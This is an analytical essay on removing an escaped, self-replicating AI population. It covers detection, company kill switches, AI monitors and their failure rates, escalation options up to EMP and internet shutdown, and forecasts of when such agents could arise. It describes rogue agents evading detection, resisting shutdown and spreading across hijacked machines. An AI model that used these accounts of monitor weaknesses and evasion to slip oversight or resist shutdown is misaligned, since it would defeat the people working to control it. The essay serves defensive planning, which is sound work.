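As far as is publicly known, nobody has yet had to track down an escaped AI system that kept itself running on rented or hijacked computers. Analysts therefore have only plans, crisis exercises and engineering estimates of how removal would work. They mostly think targeted shutdowns are worth preparing, but are pessimistic about the drastic measures that would remain if such a system had already spread around the world.

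### Detection before disruption

Much of the planning concerns highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human direction. A government or gang could use such an agent for hacking, but it would become a rogue AI if its operators lost control. That seems unlikely with the earliest versions, because a rogue agent would have to support itself, keep to its own goals and resist several parties trying to shut it down.

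Planners sort the countermeasures into four layers. The last column of the table translates them into the terms of the growth equation.

| Layer | Examples | Effect on a rogue population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | Securing the weights of capable models, limiting who can use them | Fewer or later escapes |
| Defend | Finding and patching flaws automatically | Lowers the success rate, p |
| Detect | Decoy systems, shared warnings | None directly, but disruption depends on it |
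| Disrupt | Checks on who rents compute or moves money, blocking network traffic | Raises the loss rate, μ; some checks also lower p |

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want governments to put detection first, since nobody can shut down an agent they haven't noticed. Older botnets ran the same program on every machine, so one signature could identify every copy. An agent that adapts at every step may not have a stable signature, and it may look much like lawful agents on the same network. If it uses several companies' services, each company sees only part of what it does.

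They propose decoys that attract and record autonomous attackers, AI systems that sort the growing number of alerts, a standard format for warnings, and an international exchange where model developers and cloud companies share what they see. They also say that almost nothing is known about how such agents behave on a network. This seriously weakens any estimate of removal, because defenders can't shut down units they can't find. If a population adds 30% per round and 20% stop on their own, defenders who find fewer than 10% per round cannot stop its growth, however strong their legal powers.

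*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players wanted a response plan, the ability to analyse such an attack, and more resilient infrastructure, all in place before a crisis.

### Shutdown systems at the companies

AI companies have concentrated on stopping agents that still run on the companies' own computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes their safeguards as of September 2026. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before the Hugging Face attack, the default was to let activity continue, and staff looked at an alert but did not stop the test. OpenAI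 says its goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

Anthropic has focused on whether AI monitors can spot sabotage at all. It tested its monitor ten times on each of 40 specially designed attacks. The monitor never caught 20 of them, caught eight every time and caught the other 12 some of the time. Anthropic's reported detection rate of 50% therefore seems to count an attack as caught if the monitor noticed it at least once. The detection rate for a single attempt must be between 23% and 47%, depending on how often the monitor caught those 12. Real misbehaviour may be clumsier than these attacks. But METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed.

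Companies that use AI agents can also buy an off switch. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells one that stops a single request, an agent or a whole company's account, and blocks the passwords the agent needs. Salesforce, as the seller, claims that the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

None of these systems work beyond the operator's network. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is to build chips that run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence could then stop a copy even on a stranger's server. Every country that has advanced chips would need to cooperate, and the mechanism would have to withstand skilled attempts to break it. It would also take time to have much effect. If all new chips had it from some date and the world's stock kept doubling every seven months, chips without it would still make up a quarter of the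 stock 14 months later.

### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher distinguishes two ways of losing control because they call for different plans. In an accidental loss, many AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them, as in a spiral of automated bidding for electricity. Disconnecting the systems from each other ends the problem, so he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading. In an adversarial loss, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For this case, he recommends escalating in planned steps, with officials authorising each one.

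| Severity | Against an adversarial AI | After an accidental loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using AI against it | Automatic kill switches, closed environments, human checkpoints |
| Class 1 | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying it data centres, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on compute |
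| Class 2 | Shutting down power and industry, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse | Shutdowns across several countries |

The damage rises steeply from one class to the next. Gruetzemacher warns that a loss of power could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. He thinks officials would be more willing to order such a shutdown in time if they knew that food, medicine and government would survive it. A society that can absorb the damage from its own countermeasures can therefore remove a rogue AI sooner, a benefit that the growth equation doesn't include.

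He also hopes that preparation would deter an AI system by making a takeover look less certain to succeed. This could work only on a system that plans a takeover and considers its chances of success, not on one that copies itself whenever it can.

His framework leaves out detection, partly because he expects catastrophic incidents to be easier to notice than small ones. He is probably right, but the cheap Class 0 measures are also less likely to be enough for an incident that everybody notices.

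### Last-resort options

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do quickly and alone against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened the government's survival or human well-being on a large scale. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, though he expects these to be better whenever the target is known.

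The most violent option is to set off nuclear explosions high above the Earth, each producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. One explosion gives a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody knows how much the pulses would damage the AI. A building with metal walls and no windows cuts the strength of the field tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

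Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but hardly easier. The US government might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American and the rest are in allied countries. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI might not need them. The companies that carry the internet's main traffic are more important, and many of them are outside the United States. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown infeasible because there are more than 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables, though disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key cables could disrupt most traffic.

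Even a successful internet shutdown would leave the existing copies of the AI running. People would have to find them without the internet to coordinate the search.

Vermeer's last option is to release specialised AI tools. One kind would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, and the other would look for it and delete it. These tools could do less harm to bystanders than a pulse or a shutdown, but nobody has built them for this purpose and they could get out of control. Tools that only compete for machines would also leave owners with a different infection, as in the earlier example of two worms.

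Vermeer concludes that no existing technical tool is likely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, that governments need to coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His paper suggests that there is no good fallback if removal starts too late. He deliberately excluded the case of a few hundred copies at known providers, so the paper doesn't show that removal fails there.

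### The case for acting early

The loss rate that stops growth depends on how fast the population grows, not its size, but the number of units defenders must shut down to reach that rate rises with size. The table shows this for the first example from the growth models, in which each round adds 30% and 20% stop on their own. It compares the start with five doublings later, when there are 32 times as many units.

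| | At the start | After five doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units running | 100 | 3,200 |
| Units added per round | 30 | 960 |
| Units that stop on their own per round | 20 | 640 |
| Shutdowns needed per round to stop growth | 10 | 320 |

Suppose a population of 100 units grows 10% per round, and a team can shut down 50 units per round. If the team starts at once, it cuts the population to 60, then to 16, and finishes in the third round. If it waits for five doublings, it faces 3,200 units, which grow to 3,470 in the next round despite the shutdowns. The team can eliminate the population only if it starts while there are fewer than 500 units, and without shutdowns the population reaches that number after about 17 rounds.

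The calculation exaggerates how much harder delay makes removal if shutting down one unit helps with others. A cloud company may stop 50 copies by closing one account. A larger population also attracts more attention, and a seized server can lead investigators to other copies. The effort then depends more on how many providers and countries host the units than on how many units there are. If the population grows from 100 units at two providers to 3,200 at ten, investigators may have five times as much work instead of 32 times.

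Some agents might depend on so few providers that having many copies would barely protect them. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents that consist of a few text files and use a model that somebody else runs. They can copy themselves much more easily than an agent that has to move its weights. But if they all used one company's model, that company could stop thousands of them at once, provided it could identify their requests. The post still recommends planning ahead, because variation and selection among the copies could make the threat escalate quickly.

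Early action is also worth more if agents need a critical size, because defenders who act before the population reaches that size only have to keep it from growing past it. The agents may also switch to a better model while defenders wait, which would make the population harder to remove as well as larger.

### Objections to removal

Removal may fail. Conficker and Mozi survived for years, and copies that hide well would be the last to go. But defenders can stop growth without finding every copy, as long as they keep finding enough of them in every round. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic thinks the trade-off between speed and stealth favours defenders, because a worm that spreads quickly produces conspicuous traffic. An agent that slows down to avoid notice lengthens its doubling time, which gives defenders longer to prepare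 even if they can't see it.

**Removal may harm bystanders.** This objection is decisive against an electromagnetic pulse in nearly every case and strong against closing whole data centres. It is weak against closing a rented account or isolating an infected TV box, where the harm is small and easy to undo. Because the harmful options are for late stages, the objection supports early removal more than inaction.

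The best argument for some patience is that removal may also hit legitimate agents. If a million lawful agents and 100 rogue ones ran on the same services, a detector that caught 95% of the rogue agents and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 95 rogue agents and 10,000 lawful ones.

| Situation | Rogue agents flagged | Lawful agents flagged | Share of flagged agents that are rogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
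| 100 rogue agents | 95 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 3,200 rogue agents, five doublings later | 3,040 | 10,000 | 23% |
| 100 rogue agents, but 99% of lawful agents carry a verified identifier | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Early on, nearly every agent the detector flags is innocent, so pausing flagged agents while somebody checks, as OpenAI's rule requires, does much less harm than deleting them. Identifiers help even more, because defenders can concentrate on the agents without one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose introducing them first for agents that deal with critical infrastructure. The last row assumes that rogue agents can't get or steal an identifier, which is optimistic.

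An agent outside anyone's control may be doing honest work. One participant in the online discussion of *Personality self-replicators* expects that people will be happy to trade with most self-copying agents, because honest trade is a much larger part of the economy than crime. If so, that would be a reason to pursue the agents that attack or defraud people first. The prediction is less reassuring about agents whose behaviour could change when they switch to a new model.

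**Removal may need other countries' consent.** Gruetzemacher notes that acting against an AI system entrenched in several countries means either coordinating with them or violating their sovereignty. John Thickstun told Gulf News that he could imagine a model being shut down in one place and reappearing in Russia, out of reach, though he considers this unrealistic for now. Much of the removal needs no treaty, because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute and can close accounts on their own machines. But a single country that refused to help could shelter a population of AIs that kept sending out copies, and defenders elsewhere could limit that flow but not end it.

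**Hardening and identity checks might be enough.** If hardening cuts the 30 units gained in the first example to 24, and cloud companies' routine fraud checks raise the 20 lost to 25, the population shrinks, though neither measure would achieve this alone. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, gives a reason to expect such limits to work. He says providers can cut off a swarm that uses commercial models, while a swarm on open-weight models has to pay for compute, and he calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

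The objection is right that stopping growth doesn't always require investigators to track down a particular rogue AI. But closing fraudulent accounts still counts as removal, even if the company doesn't know what the customer is. The constraint is also weaker than Lee implies if the AI runs on stolen accounts or hijacked machines, because somebody else pays.

**Some replicators may be permanent.** According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026), Anthropic's researchers want people to harden systems so that replicators spread less easily, but also to prepare for a world where replicators are "here to stay". They expect many agents to run on hardware of all kinds, some of it outside human control. A permanent population can still be small and stable, like the escaped agents in Cadotte's example, but only if losses keep exceeding what each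 group of escapees adds. Accepting that some replicators will always exist is therefore a reason to keep removing them.

### Three dated forecasts

The forecasts concern different abilities, so they can't simply be averaged.

| Who and when | Date | What would become possible | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's researchers, October 2026 | End of 2026 | A model small enough for cheap devices could copy itself without help | Small models keep improving at their past rate |
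| Dario Amodei, September 2026 | March to September 2027 | A swarm could take over the internet with a lasting botnet | Progress keeps accelerating, and a stronger swarm is as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face |
| Analysts of cyber-capable agents, March 2026 | 2028–2030 | An agent could run long attacks on well-defended networks by itself | The length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every seven to eight months |

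Anthropic's forecast, reported by The Korea Times, is the earliest and describes the weakest agent. Anthropic says its estimate of how far an AI worm could spread is rough because it is based on one type of device and one earlier botnet, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, found the results unsurprising but noted that nobody had independently verified them. He thinks people who use AI for hacking are currently a bigger threat than AI acting alone.

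The researchers are also unsure what form replication would take. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes them saying that a model could spread slowly across insecure devices, a powerful model could quickly break into data centres, or a model could scam people to obtain compute. Their date applies to the slow spread.

Amodei's forecast is the most disputed. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he worries that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover in 6 to 12 months. He does not predict that one will attempt it, and he gave few details of how it would happen. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies, and she asked what "take over" would mean in practice.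 Greg Notch of the security company Expel calls the idea of a malicious swarm far-fetched. But a swarm could cause enormous damage without controlling everything, and Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thinks compromising a few widely used software suppliers would be enough.

The third forecast, 2028–2030, may be too late. It assumes that the length of the cyber tasks AI can do doubles about every eight months, but AISI has since measured a doubling time of 4.7 months. If the wait shrinks in proportion, the forecast becomes roughly spring 2027 to the end of 2028. But success in tests may not carry over to real networks, where defenders react, and that could make the dates later again.

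Some earlier timelines have proved too short. Ånestrand's scenario of 100,000 rogue AIs in November 2026 has not come true as far as public reports show, and that many would be hard to miss.

### The time left once an agent is loose

All three dates are estimates of when an agent might be able to grow. They don't cover when one will escape or how long defenders would then have. Suppose the ability exists at the end of 2026, 100 copies get loose that day, and society can absorb the damage from up to 100,000. If the copies double every four months, they reach that limit at the end of April 2030. If they double every four days and nothing stops them, they reach it in the second week of February 2027.

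The time available also depends on how many copies escape. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the Hugging Face attack within days, so an escape may begin with more than a handful of copies. Ten thousand copies would need only 3.3 doublings, instead of ten, to reach 100,000. That would take 13 months in the slow case and 13 days in the fast one, if the copies could find enough compute outside their developer's control.

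Amodei argues in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. The delay would postpone when a dangerous agent becomes possible, and better alignment could make escapes rarer. Once an agent had escaped, a slowdown would help mainly by delaying the better models it could switch to, and only if developers of open-weight models slowed down as well.

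The faster a rogue AI population doubles, the faster defenders have to remove it. Manifold Security found a median disclosure delay of 70 days. In that time, a population that doubles every four months grows by about half, which leaves defenders time to organise. One that doubles every four days would grow about 185,000-fold if it met no losses or shortages. To keep up with the faster population, defenders would need warnings from cloud companies and internet providers within a day or two, and the authority to act on them before the next doubling.
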